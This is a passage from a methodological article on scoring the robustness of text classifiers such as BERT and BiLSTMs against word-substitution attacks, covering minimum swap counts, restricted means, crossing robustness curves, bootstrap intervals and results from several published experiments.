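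The order reverses on SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack changed 15.09% of the words for BERT and 14.91% for the BiLSTM, which slightly favours BERT, yet it flipped BERT's prediction on 84.5% of texts and the BiLSTM's on 76.4%. On both datasets, the average over successful attacks favours the model that fails more often. These averages differ only slightly, though, and the attacks and the full checks used different samples of texts.

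### The restricted mean

The restricted mean combines frequency and severity in one number that is always finite. The analyst chooses a cap $K$, replaces every count above $K$ with $K$, including the infinite ones, and takes the average over all the texts. Capping the counts is the same as stopping the sum of AUA scores after $K$ terms:

$$R(K)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(m_i,K)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}A(k)=\phi(K)\,\mu(K)+K\,\bigl(1-\phi(K)\bigr)$$

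In the last form, texts that break within $K$ swaps contribute their average minimum, and the others contribute $K$. For LeNet with a cap of 20 levels, the restricted mean rises from 19.46 before the training to 19.58 after it. The change is small because more than 90% of the images are at the cap in both cases, but it has the right sign.

In the ten-text example, a cap of 8 gives an average of 4 before training and 5 after. With a cap of 6, the average would be 4 both times, because a text that takes six swaps would count the same as one that never breaks. A cap can hide an improvement among the most robust texts, but it can't make it look like a decline.

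Image researchers use the same construction under other names. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends the area under the accuracy curve up to the largest perturbation considered, scaled so that 1 is best. Dividing $R(K)$ by $K$ gives the equivalent for word swaps.

Yang and colleagues ran full checks of up to four swaps on MR and SNLI, so the cap can be 5 in a worked example. $A(k)$ is the share of texts for which they found no wrong label with up to $k$ swaps. We assume that the classifier labelled all the texts correctly at the start, so $A(0)$ is 1. For BERT on MR, the restricted mean is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.435 + 0.325 = 3.16.

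| | $A(1)$ | $A(2)$ | $A(3)$ | $A(4)$ | Restricted mean, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, BERT | 80.00% | 60.00% | 43.50% | 32.50% | 3.16 |
| MR, BiLSTM | 64.00% | 42.00% | 28.00% | 22.00% | 2.56 |
| SNLI, BERT | 28.57% | 11.99% | 7.63% | 6.42% | 1.55 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 43.10% | 23.13% | 17.48% | 15.37% | 1.99 |

BERT is more robust on MR and the BiLSTM on SNLI. On IMDb, where the checks stopped at three swaps, a cap of 4 gives 3.23 for BERT and 3.07 for the BiLSTM. A lower cap can only lower the score, so comparing these figures directly with those for MR, which has a higher cap, makes IMDb reviews look easier to break than they are. With a cap of 4, BERT would score 2.84 on MR.

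If Yang and colleagues included mislabelled texts in their samples, $A(0)$ would be the clean accuracy, which is 89.6% for BERT on MR and 82.5% for the BiLSTM. The restricted means would fall to 3.06 for BERT and 2.38 for the BiLSTM, and their order would stay the same.

#### Choosing the cap

Once the cap $K$ exceeds the largest finite count, raising it by 1 increases $R(K)$ by exactly the AUA under an unlimited budget. A very high cap therefore ranks classifiers by that AUA, regardless of their accuracy at small budgets. A cap of 1 ranks them by clean accuracy, since $R(1)=A(0)$.

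Between these extremes, the choice should depend on the attacks that matter in practice. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) criticises one area-based score for using the entire curve above a baseline, regardless of the classifier's intended use. For word swaps, one natural limit is the number of swaps after which readers no longer reliably give the altered text its original label. Robustness beyond that point has little value, because the altered texts are no longer adversarial examples. The label audit described earlier can supply this number.

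A cap of $K$ also reduces computation, because the analyst only needs to know whether each text survives each budget up to $K-1$. Checking every version with up to four swaps therefore gives an exact restricted mean with a cap of 5, which is much less work than finding the exact minimum for texts that need 20 swaps.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, suggest a way to set the upper limit for images without choosing it by hand. For each image they take the largest minimum that any of the compared models achieves, and they measure every model's area up to the point where this combined curve reaches zero. The method doesn't carry over to word swaps if some text is unflippable for even one of the classifiers, because the combined curve then never reaches zero. This problem doesn't arise with images, since large enough pixel changes will eventually flip any classifier's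 prediction, whereas an attacker can try every word on a candidate list without success. Using one limit for all the models is still worth copying, because the areas wouldn't be comparable if each model had its own.

#### When only bounds are available

Bounds on each text's minimum also give bounds on the restricted mean $R(K)$. Capping the lower bounds at $K$ and averaging them gives a lower bound on $R(K)$, and doing the same with the upper bounds gives an upper bound. A text on which every attack failed has no known upper bound, so it counts as $K$ in the upper average.

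If the analyst has run several attacks, the upper bound for each text is the smallest count any of them found. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, also recommends combining attacks example by example. Suppose one attack needs 2 swaps on the first text and 6 on the second, while another needs 6 and 2. Both attacks average 4, so reporting the better average would give an upper bound of 4 on the mean minimum, but taking the smaller count for each text lowers that bound to 2.

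Bastani and colleagues show how much weak upper bounds can distort a curve. An earlier algorithm estimated LeNet's adversarial frequency at 1.32%, while theirs, which found smaller changes, estimated it at 7.15%. After LeNet was trained on the earlier algorithm's examples, that algorithm's estimate fell by a quarter, to 0.99%, but theirs fell only to 6.97%, so most of the apparent gain was resistance to the earlier algorithm.

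### Curves that cross

If one classifier's accuracy is higher than another's at every budget, the first also wins on every restricted mean and on the plain mean if that exists. This is the case in all the pairs from Yang and colleagues, as far as their checks go, so the choice of cap can't change the order. The trouble starts when the curves cross, as in this invented example with five texts:

| | Minimum swap counts | AUA, budget of 3 | AUA, budget of 5 | MMWS | Restricted mean, cap of 5 | Restricted mean, cap of 8 |
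|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier C | 2, 2, 2, 10, 10 | 40% | 40% | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Classifier D | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

D has the higher accuracy under attack at a budget of 3 swaps, and C has the higher accuracy at a budget of 5. C has the higher MMWS because of two texts that take ten swaps. The restricted mean is higher for D when the cap is below 7 and higher for C when it is above 7. All of these results are correct, but someone defending against an attacker who makes two or three swaps should choose D despite its lower MMWS.

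Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the whole relationship instead of choosing one point. Their robustness curve shows the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong within each perturbation size, so for word swaps it is $1-A(k)$. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then used such curves to compare published image models. The table shows the share of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that four specially trained models got wrong. The models are labelled by training method, and the rows give the largest permitted change to any pixel:

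| Permitted change | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margins with adversarial training | Universal margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Ordinary adversarial training falls from first place to last as the threshold rises, and all three thresholds are within the range that researchers commonly use. Risse and colleagues also prove that two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite lists of thresholds with no threshold in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers where one classifier is more robust at every threshold on the first list and the other is more robust at every threshold on the second.

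Scionis and colleagues found that crossings also change the order of larger rankings. Of 20 defended models on CIFAR-10, 17 moved at least five places as the perturbation limit, measured by Euclidean distance, varied. Yet when Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, they found that 12 gave results for only one threshold.

An area under the curve gives one stable ranking, but that ranking depends on how much weight each budget gets. MMWS weights all budgets equally, so raising one text's minimum from 1 to 2 swaps adds as much as raising another's from 20 to 21. The first improvement probably matters more, since attacks with one or two swaps are easier to carry out and harder to notice. The curve should therefore accompany the average whenever two classifiers' curves cross.

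### Mislabelled texts

Because mislabelled texts count as zero, MMWS mixes accuracy with robustness. For the plain mean, the mixture is a simple product:

$$\mathrm{MMWS}=A(0)\times(\text{average minimum over the correctly labelled texts})$$

If misclassified texts count as 0 swaps, the average over all texts equals clean accuracy times the average over correctly classified texts. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 80% and an average of 5 swaps on its correct texts therefore scores 4. One with an accuracy of 90% and an average of 4.6 scores 4.14, although its correct texts are easier to break. The restricted mean over all texts is the same kind of product. Both rankings are useful, but the first average combines accuracy with robustness, while the second measures robustness only on correct texts, so the analyst should report clean accuracy and both averages.

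If each classifier's average includes only the texts it labels correctly, the classifiers are compared on different sets of texts. The less accurate one may then look more robust because the hard texts it mislabels are left out of its average. Comparing the two on the texts that both label correctly removes this difference, but the report also needs to give the size of that shared set.

Bastani and colleagues instead define robustness as the distance to any change in the classifier's own prediction, and Göpfert and colleagues offer this as an alternative that they call the margin curve. A mislabelled text then gets a positive count, which with two labels is the number of swaps needed to correct the mistake. This count suits a study of how stable predictions are, but in an MMWS calculation it would raise a classifier's score when its wrong predictions are hard to change.

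Counting mislabelled texts as zero doesn't fully protect the score against useless classifiers. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) examined a metric similar to MMWS that is used for smoothed image classifiers. The average certified radius is the average distance within which the label provably can't change, with mislabelled images counted as zero. They prove that a classifier that gives every image the same label can reach an arbitrarily high average if the certification uses enough random samples.

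A classifier that labels every film review positive is right about half of the time on a balanced dataset, and no word swap can change its predictions. Its MMWS is infinite, and its restricted mean with a cap of 5 is 2.5, counting misclassified texts as zero. The BiLSTM's 2.56 on MR covers only correctly labelled texts. Multiplying it by the model's clean accuracy of 82.5% gives 2.11, so the useless classifier would outrank the BiLSTM. BERT, at 2.83, would stay ahead.

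One remedy is to count only the area above the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for two balanced labels, so that the constant classifier scores zero. The score that *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* criticises does this. Reporting clean accuracy next to the restricted mean also exposes the constant classifier.

Sun and colleagues found that this kind of bias had affected real research. Compared with simple training on noisy images, the methods that achieved a higher average certified radius did better on easy images and worse on hard ones. In their survey, ten papers customised a model and claimed a new best result. Seven of these based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius. Sun and colleagues then reached a new best average on CIFAR-10 with training that deliberately ignored hard images.

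Their argument applies only partly to MMWS. The certified radius grows very steeply as the vote among noisy copies approaches unanimity, which gives easy images extra weight. Swap counts don't have this effect. But a developer could still raise MMWS by greatly increasing the number of swaps needed to change the classification of texts that are already hard to break, while losing accuracy on others. The first few columns of a table of $A(k)$ would show the lost accuracy.

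### Text length and the median

A minimum swap count can't exceed the number of replaceable words, so its maximum is much lower for nine-word SST-2 sentences than for full IMDb reviews. Scores from datasets with different text lengths therefore aren't comparable, even with the same classifier design and the same rule for candidate lists. When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, length can't favour one of them in this way, but it still affects how much each text contributes to the average.

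If nine short texts each have a minimum of 2 swaps and one long text has a minimum of 30, the mean is 4.8, more than twice the minimum for nine of the ten texts. Capping the minima at 5 lowers the mean to 2.3, which describes most of the set better.

Dividing each count by the number of words is the usual correction, but it has the opposite bias. One swap in a five-word text is 20% and ten swaps in a 200-word text are 5%, even though the second attack needed ten times as many swaps. Dividing by the number of replaceable words is more informative, because it shows what share of those words the attacker had to change. A simpler solution is to report the restricted mean separately for short, medium and long texts. If the classifier reads only part of a text, as in the 2022 test with its 200-word limit, the relevant length is the length of that part.

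The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few very high counts. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) takes it from the robustness curve, at the point where accuracy is 50%. For word swaps, the median is the smallest budget $k$ at which $A(k)$ is at most 50%. It is finite if at least half of the texts have finite counts, so it often exists when the mean doesn't.

On MR, the median is 3 for BERT and 2 for the BiLSTM. On SNLI it is 1 for both, although their restricted means are 1.55 and 1.99. A whole-number median is too coarse for classifiers that mostly break within one or two swaps. The restricted mean also works for the SST-2 model trained on minimal examples, whose median is infinite because more than half of its texts are unflippable (its AUA is 51.6%).

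The mean and the median can also rank classifiers differently. In the example with crossing curves, classifier C has the higher mean (5.2 against 4) but the lower median (2 against 4). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares full curves with median distances and with accuracy at one fixed budget, and recommends the curves. For word swaps, the restricted mean is usually the better main figure to report, with the median as a useful check.

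### Intervals for a difference between classifiers

A test set is a sample of the texts a classifier might meet, so a difference between two averages may be due to chance. The easiest way to judge this is a paired bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each text, write down the capped count for both classifiers and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw as many texts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
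3. Average the differences for the texts drawn.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 10,000 times and sort the results. The range that contains the middle 95% is the interval for the true difference.

Pairing matters because some texts are hard to flip for any classifier. If both classifiers are tested on the same texts, this shared difficulty cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other. Suppose the counts have a standard deviation of 3 for each classifier, the test set has 1,000 texts, and the correlation between the two classifiers' counts is 0.7. The margin of error on the difference is then about 0.14 swaps with pairing and 0.26 without it.

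The certified shares from Yang and colleagues give the distribution of capped counts but not the individual pairs, so they allow a rough calculation without pairing. With 200 texts per classifier, BERT's lead of 0.60 on MR has a margin of error of about 0.30, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The BiLSTM's lead of 0.44 on SNLI has a margin of about 0.25. On IMDb, BERT's lead of 0.16 has a margin of about 0.22, so the results don't settle which model is more robust. The SNLI and IMDb margins are less certain because the published percentages don't fit a sample of exactly 200.

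These intervals account only for the choice of texts, not for errors in the candidate lists, gaps between upper and lower bounds, or the variation from retraining the same network with a different random seed. If the analyst has only bounds, the cautious approach is to subtract the upper bound for the classifier ranked as less robust from the lower bound for the other classifier on each text, then bootstrap those differences. An interval entirely above zero supports the ranking.

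### What to report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks for clean accuracy and for a curve of attack success against perturbation size that continues until every attack succeeds. With word swaps the curve may never get that far, so it should continue until it is flat. A report on minimum swap counts should contain:

- the number of texts, how the analyst selected them, their lengths, and how many replaceable words they have;
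- the clean accuracy, and the AUA without a budget as an exact share or as a range;
- a table or plot of $A(k)$ for every budget from zero to the point where the curve levels off or the checks stop;
- the restricted mean with its cap, the reason for that cap, and a statement that the analyst chose it before seeing the results;
- the plain MMWS only if AUA without a budget is zero;
- the average over all texts, with mislabelled ones counted as zero, and the average over the texts that every compared classifier labels correctly;
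- the share of texts with a proven minimum, the share with only bounds, and the share that the solver or attack abandoned at a time limit;
- the paired difference between classifiers with its 95% interval;
- a file with one row per text, containing the capped count or the bounds for each classifier, so that readers can try another cap or a median for themselves.

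## Comparing models whose accuracy under attack is zero

To test MMWS, Tomonari and colleagues trained the same small network in three ways for both IMDb and SST-2. The baseline model learned from ordinary texts alone. The other two had adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data in each training loop. One used examples from TextFooler, and the other used examples from the integer-program solver, which had as few word swaps as possible.

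### The 2022 experiment

Tomonari and colleagues scored the models on random samples of 1,000 IMDb reviews and 500 SST-2 sentences. The AUA figures have no budget.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | AUA | MMWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Baseline | 81.9% | 0% | 4.81 |
| IMDb | Trained on TextFooler's examples | 81.5% | 0% | 5.86 |
| IMDb | Trained on minimal examples | 80.7% | 0% | 7.28 |
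| SST-2 | Baseline | 83.8% | 28.0% | 1.99 |
| SST-2 | Trained on TextFooler's examples | 82.0% | 47.8% | 2.31 |
| SST-2 | Trained on minimal examples | 82.0% | 51.6% | 2.49 |

All three models have zero accuracy under attack (AUA) on IMDb, so AUA can't rank them. Compared with the baseline, mean minimum word swaps (MMWS) is 22% higher for the model trained on TextFooler's examples and 51% higher for the one trained on minimal examples. Reviews average 159 words, so the baseline's score corresponds to replacing about 3.0% of the words, and the other two scores to about 3.7% and 4.6%. The model trained on minimal examples is the most robust, but it is still easy to break because an attacker needs to replace only about one word in 22 on average.

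On SST-2, AUA already separates the models, and MMWS ranks them in the same order. MMWS is also harder to interpret on SST-2 because it probably leaves out the texts whose labels the attack could not change. The results probably differ between the datasets because of text length. An attacker often runs out of permitted swaps in a nine-word sentence before the label changes, but a full review has enough to change it every time.

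Every IMDb review flips, so the IMDb averages include every review. Averages over only the flipped texts can mislead when some texts don't flip, as *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) found when it tracked models through adversarial training. The attack's success rate kept falling, while the average share of replaced words rose and then began to fall. The paper's explanation is that the models first learned to resist the examples with many replacements, which left mainly those with few.

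TextFooler and the exact search gave the same AUA for all six models. Both used the same candidate lists, so TextFooler flipped every text that could be flipped with them. This is probably easier on such a small network than on BERT. If swaps affect the network's confidence almost independently, TextFooler can keep adding harmful swaps until the confidence is close to the lowest the lists allow.

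The exact search therefore changed only the swap counts. Tomonari and colleagues plot TextFooler's counts next to the minimal ones but don't publish their averages, so it isn't clear whether TextFooler's counts would have ranked the IMDb models in the same order. The experiment shows that counting swaps can distinguish models with an AUA of zero, but not that the counts must be exact minimums. However, Sun and Ruan's results suggest that loose counts can put models in the wrong order.

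### Would a swap budget have been enough?

Accuracy under attack is zero on IMDb only because the attacker has no limit on how many words it can swap. Tomonari and colleagues acknowledge that a limit could be set, but argue it would need careful adjustment for each dataset.

AUA would certainly have separated the three models at some budget. MMWS is the sum of the AUA scores at every budget, so two models with different MMWS must also differ in AUA at one or more budgets. The model trained on minimal examples leads the baseline by 2.47 swaps, and the published histograms for IMDb end at 40. If no review needs more than 40 swaps, this lead must come from budgets of 1 to 39, because the baseline has the higher clean accuracy (AUA at a budget of 0). The lead then averages just over 6 points of AUA across those 39 budgets, so it must be at least that large at one of them. The largest lead is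 probably much bigger and occurs at a budget of several swaps, close to the models' average minimums.

Choosing the budget in advance is difficult. Li and colleagues allowed attackers to change 10% of the words in an IMDb review, which is about 16 swaps in a review of 159 words. That is more than twice the best model's average minimum, so all three models might still have scored close to zero. In a nine-word SST-2 sentence, the same rule allows less than one swap. A fixed budget of five swaps might suit the IMDb models, but it would let an attacker replace more than half of the nine-word sentence.

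Researchers could also look at the results and then pick the budget that favours their own model. MMWS removes that choice, but so does a plot of AUA at every budget, which takes no extra computation once the minimums are known. Tomonari and colleagues' argument therefore applies to reporting AUA at a single budget, but not to reporting the whole curve. Guo and colleagues compare attacks with a similar plot, which shows the share of adversarial examples at or below each perturbation rate (the percentage of words changed).

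Some recent studies limit the attacker's queries to the classifier instead of its word swaps. In one *PivotAttack* (2026) comparison, which allows 100 queries per text, two older attacks, LeapAttack and HLBB, flipped a convolutional network's predictions on only 10.0% and 11.9% of Yelp reviews. A query limit can keep accuracy under attack well above zero, but the score then depends on how efficiently the attack uses its queries and doesn't show how many swaps the classifier can withstand. *PivotAttack* reports the perturbation rate separately, at 2.6% for LeapAttack and 2.9% for HLBB.

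### Training and scoring with the same method

The best model in the 2022 experiment was trained on the solver's examples and then scored with the same solver. Bastani and colleagues noted that researchers often measure a network's improvement with the same algorithm that produced its adversarial training examples. They showed that such a network may have learned to resist that algorithm while staying just as vulnerable to another.

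They tested this on LeNet with an earlier algorithm and a new one of their own. They trained one copy of LeNet on each algorithm's examples, then measured both copies with both algorithms. The table gives the adversarial frequency (the share of images whose classification changes) after two rounds of training.

| Network | Measured by the earlier algorithm | Measured by the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
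| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on the earlier algorithm's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained on the new algorithm's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Each algorithm found the lowest frequency in the network trained on that algorithm's examples. Training on the new algorithm's examples helped against both algorithms, but training on the earlier algorithm's examples barely helped against the new one.

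An exact search rules out this problem for MMWS. If the solver proves that the minimum for a review is nine swaps, no other search can flip it with fewer from the same lists. The model may still have learned from the solver's examples, but it can't raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the search. This argument doesn't apply to counts from an ordinary attack. If a model were both trained and scored with TextFooler, a higher count might only mean that TextFooler had become worse at finding short attacks on it.

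The candidate lists are a more serious concern. During training, a model may learn from many examples that a review stays positive when "ravishing" replaces "charming". If the same pair is on the lists used for testing, the model's score will rise even if it handles other synonyms no better. The baseline was not trained on such examples, so this could inflate the lead of both adversarially trained models. Training on minimal examples may give a further advantage, because it concentrates on the swaps that flip labels most efficiently, and those swaps determine MMWS.

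Other studies disagree about how well adversarial training protects against new attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, cites a finding that it works only against the attack that supplied the training examples. But in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on examples from a word-swap attack that needs little computation, and both models also became more robust to other word-swap attacks.

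These results may be compatible if protection carries over mainly to attacks that make similar changes. Tamber and colleagues tested text-scoring models against a wider range of changes, including inserted sentences and swapped words. They found that a single training method often helped only against a narrow set of attacks, while a combination of methods gave broader protection. The gains in the 2022 experiment could therefore extend to attacks that use other lists of close synonyms but not to other kinds of attack.

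The analyst could test this directly by building a second set of candidate lists from another source, such as WordNet, removing every word pair that appeared in the training examples, and recomputing the minimums for all three models. If the lead over the baseline disappeared, the models had probably learned specific word pairs. If it remained, they had probably learned something more general about synonyms.

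### Chance and mislabelled texts

Tomonari and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the standard deviations of the swap counts, and they don't mention repeated training runs. We can still estimate how large the standard deviations would have to be for the choice of reviews to explain the results. With 1,000 reviews and a standard deviation of 6 for each model, the margin of error on a difference would be about 0.5 swaps, even without pairing the reviews. The published differences are 1.05 swaps between the baseline and the model trained on TextFooler's examples, and 1.42 between that model and the one trained on minimal examples. The standard deviation would have to be about 12 for the margin to reach even the smaller difference. This is about twice the mean for either model in that comparison, which seems unlikely for counts on an axis that ends at 40.

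The SST-2 results are less clear. With 500 sentences, the margin of error on a difference in AUA is about 6 points without pairing. Adversarial training raised AUA by about 20 points or more, well beyond that margin, but the two adversarially trained models differ by only 3.8 points, or 19 sentences. A paired test would count the sentences that only one of these two models classified correctly under attack. If there were fewer than about 94, the difference would be larger than chance alone would usually produce.

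Two networks trained in the same way can differ in robustness because their starting weights are random, and a larger test set can't measure that variation. The only available check is that the three models ranked in the same order on both datasets. If the training method made no difference, they would rank in this order on both datasets only one time in 36. If both kinds of adversarial training helped equally, the model trained on minimal examples would still come first on both datasets one time in four. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that adversarial training helped than that minimal examples are better than TextFooler's. Training each model five times with different starting weights would give a clearer answer.

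Differences in clean accuracy don't explain the ranking on IMDb. If mislabelled reviews count as zero, we can divide each MMWS by the clean accuracy to get the average over correctly labelled reviews:

| IMDb model | Published MMWS | Average over correctly labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.81 | 5.9 |
| Trained on TextFooler's examples | 5.86 | 7.2 |
| Trained on minimal examples | 7.28 | 9.0 |

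The order is the same, and the gaps are slightly wider because the more robust models are also slightly less accurate. Tomonari and colleagues don't say how they counted mislabelled reviews, so they may have left them out of the published figures. If they did, counting those reviews as zero would lower the averages to 3.9, 4.8 and 5.9, still in the same order.

### Evidence from larger models

The networks in the 2022 experiment were far smaller than the classifiers in common use, but larger models can also have an AUA close to zero. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% on IMDb against BERT, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. The attack still succeeded 97.9% of the time against BERT with SHIELD, a defence against adversarial attacks. These success rates give almost no basis for choosing between the undefended models, and little more for judging the defence.

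AUA on IMDb can stay above zero, however. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word with a similar one. Accuracy under these swaps was 8% with ordinary training and 35% when the researchers added altered texts to the training data. It rose to 75% when they trained the model to minimize a proven upper limit on its worst-case error. An analyst could rank these three models by AUA alone, without swap counts.

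#### Similar success rates but different amounts of change

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report the closest recent parallel to the IMDb result in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack keeps several altered versions of a text at each step and can replace or delete words. They ran it on a BiLSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa, using five misinformation tasks. On four of them, it succeeded on at least 97% of texts against every model. The table also gives the average character similarity between the original and altered texts, where 1 means identical and lower values mean the attack changed more.

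| Task | Success rate: BiLSTM, BERT, RoBERTa | Character similarity: BiLSTM, BERT, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| News credibility | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.99, 0.97, 0.91 |
| Propaganda | 97%, 98%, 97% | 0.90, 0.89, 0.79 |
| Fact checking | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 99%, 98%, 100% | 0.92, 0.92, 0.91 |

On news credibility and propaganda, the attack had to change much more of the text to fool RoBERTa, although the attack's success rates don't show this. The number of changed words also differed by model across all five tasks, including rumour detection. The BiLSTM had the most adversarial examples with one to three changed words, and RoBERTa had the fewest. The order was reversed for examples with four or more.

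Fazla and colleagues tuned the search separately for each model and task, which makes most of these comparisons less reliable. The exception is BERT and RoBERTa on the propaganda task, where both searches kept 60 versions at each step and considered 80 replacements for a word. Success rates differed by one point, but average similarity to the original text was 0.89 for BERT and 0.79 for RoBERTa. This is good evidence that the amount of change can distinguish larger models when success rates can't. However, these results don't compare minimum swap counts, because the attack selects the successful version closest in meaning to the original rather than the one with the fewest changes.

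A weaker attack would have separated some of the models by success rate alone. On news credibility, BERT-Attack succeeded on 98% of texts for the BiLSTM, 96% for BERT and 67% for RoBERTa. But BeamAttack, which uses a stronger search and permits different edits, succeeded on every text for all three models. Using a weaker attack to avoid a score of zero therefore risks mistaking the attack's failures for robustness.

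Many of the altered texts were also poor adversarial examples. Human judges assessed a sample from the fact-checking task, in which 96% of the examples targeted RoBERTa. They rated only 7% as preserving the original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsensical. One edit changed "stopped being together" to "stopped being pants" in a claim about the band Rage Against the Machine. Such a replacement counts as one changed word, so stricter lists of candidate replacements could produce very different counts.

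#### When the share of changed words misleads

Singh and colleagues ran GAversary, their evolutionary search, on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. Their results are a counterexample, because accuracy after the attack distinguished the models and the amount of text changed did not.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
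| MR | Convolutional | 76.8% | 5.8% | 21.4% |
| MR | Recurrent | 77.9% | 7.0% | 20.4% |
| MR | BERT | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| AG News | Convolutional | 91.6% | 56.9% | 13.1% |
| AG News | Recurrent | 91.6% | 62.1% | 12.7% |
| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 73.2% | 12.3% |

On MR, the share of changed words is nearly the same for all three models, although BERT's accuracy after the attack is about three times as high as the others'. On AG News, the two measures rank the models' robustness in opposite orders, with BERT first and the convolutional network last by accuracy.

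The design of the attack probably explains much of this. GAversary begins by making up to five random word changes in each version of the text, and it stops as soon as one version fools the classifier. Its objective doesn't penalize extra changes. MR reviews average 20 words, so a change of about 21% is roughly four words, close to the number the search starts with. A text that needed only one swap could easily end up with four, which would hide real differences between the models.

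The averages also cover only successful attacks. On AG News, BERT still classified most texts correctly under attack, so its average may be low because it includes only the texts that were easiest to flip.

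## When another robustness score serves better

MMWS measures robustness against an attacker who can change any number of words and always finds the fewest swaps that produce a wrong label. Another score can be more useful when an evaluator faces a more restricted attacker, or no attacker at all.

### A real limit on the number of swaps

Suppose a platform lets advertisers change up to three words in an approved advertisement without a new human review, and a classifier checks the edited text. The platform needs the accuracy under attack (AUA) with a budget of three swaps, which is the share of advertisements on which no permitted edit can fool the classifier. Raising the minimum number of swaps needed to fool the classifier on an advertisement from 4 to 10 would raise MMWS but make no difference to the platform.

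Bastani and colleagues disregard changes larger than a set threshold. They usually prioritize adversarial frequency (how often an attack succeeds) over severity (how small the changes are), since a low frequency means the network is robust most of the time. For example, an attacker allowed three swaps might flip one classifier's prediction on 2% of texts, using one swap each, and another's on 40%, using three swaps each. The first classifier has the worse severity but will make far fewer mistakes.

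A pass/fail score also takes less computation, because the analyst can stop at the first version within the budget that flips the label. It also suits certificates, many of which cover only a few edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare their method with RS-Del, an older method based on random deletions, at budgets of one and two character edits. On AG News, their best classifier has a certified correct label for about eight times as many texts as RS-Del at one edit, and about 15 times as many at two. An average number of edits would add little to that comparison.

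This assumes that the limit on word swaps is set before the evaluation. If the analyst picks the limit for convenience, plotting accuracy under attack (AUA) at every limit is safer than reporting it at just one.

### Accidental changes of wording

When a translator or editor rephrases a review, nobody is choosing the words that do the most damage. The evaluator then needs to know how often a new wording changes the label. Yang and colleagues measure this with PR, the share of a text's permitted versions that the classifier labels correctly:

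$$\mathrm{PR}_r(x)=\frac{\#\{x'\in G_r(x) : f(x')=y\}}{\#\,G_r(x)}$$

Here $G_r(x)$ is the set of versions of text $x$ with at most $r$ swaps, and $y$ is the true label. A PR of 1 means that no combination of up to $r$ swaps flips the label.

Counting all the versions is rarely possible. A text with ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each has about 60 million versions, and a full film review has far more. Yang and colleagues therefore draw $N$ versions at random, each with the same probability, and use the share that the classifier labels correctly. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

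$$N>\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For a 0.5% risk of an error above 0.025, this gives 800 × ln 400 ≈ 4,793, so 4,794 versions are enough. Yang and colleagues used 5,000. The number of possible versions doesn't appear in the formula, so a long review needs no more versions than a short sentence. Halving the error requires four times as many versions. Testing 1,000 texts with 5,000 versions each takes five million runs of the classifier.

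The best attack search flipped BERT's label on 89.9% of IMDb reviews by changing less than 25% of the words. Yet 90.66% of reviews had a PR above 0.9 when up to 25% of the words could change. If both figures covered the same reviews, at least 80% would be easy to flip on purpose but hard to flip by accident. Most texts have adversarial versions, but these are a small share of all possible versions. Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are usually robust to word substitutions when no attacker is involved.

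PR can also reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues report better PR for BERT than for the BiLSTM on all three of their datasets, but the BiLSTM did better in their full checks on one of them, the sentence-pair dataset SNLI.

Both results can be correct. Suppose each of ten texts has 1,000 permitted versions. One classifier mislabels one version of every text. Another makes no mistakes on four texts but mislabels 200 versions of each of the other six. The first has an average PR of 99.9% and the second 88%, but an attacker can make the first classifier mislabel all ten texts and the second only six.

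PR needs careful reading for several reasons:

- Most versions contain close to the maximum number of swaps. With ten replaceable words and five alternatives for each, 84% of the versions with up to five swaps have exactly five. If real edits change one or two words, the analyst should set $r$ to 1 or 2.
- People don't choose synonyms at random. Yang and colleagues compare the choice to rolling a die, but a writer will use some words on the list often and others never.
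- A PR of 0.9 is poor protection against a persistent attacker, because one random version in ten flips the label. Someone who keeps trying would succeed after about ten attempts on average.
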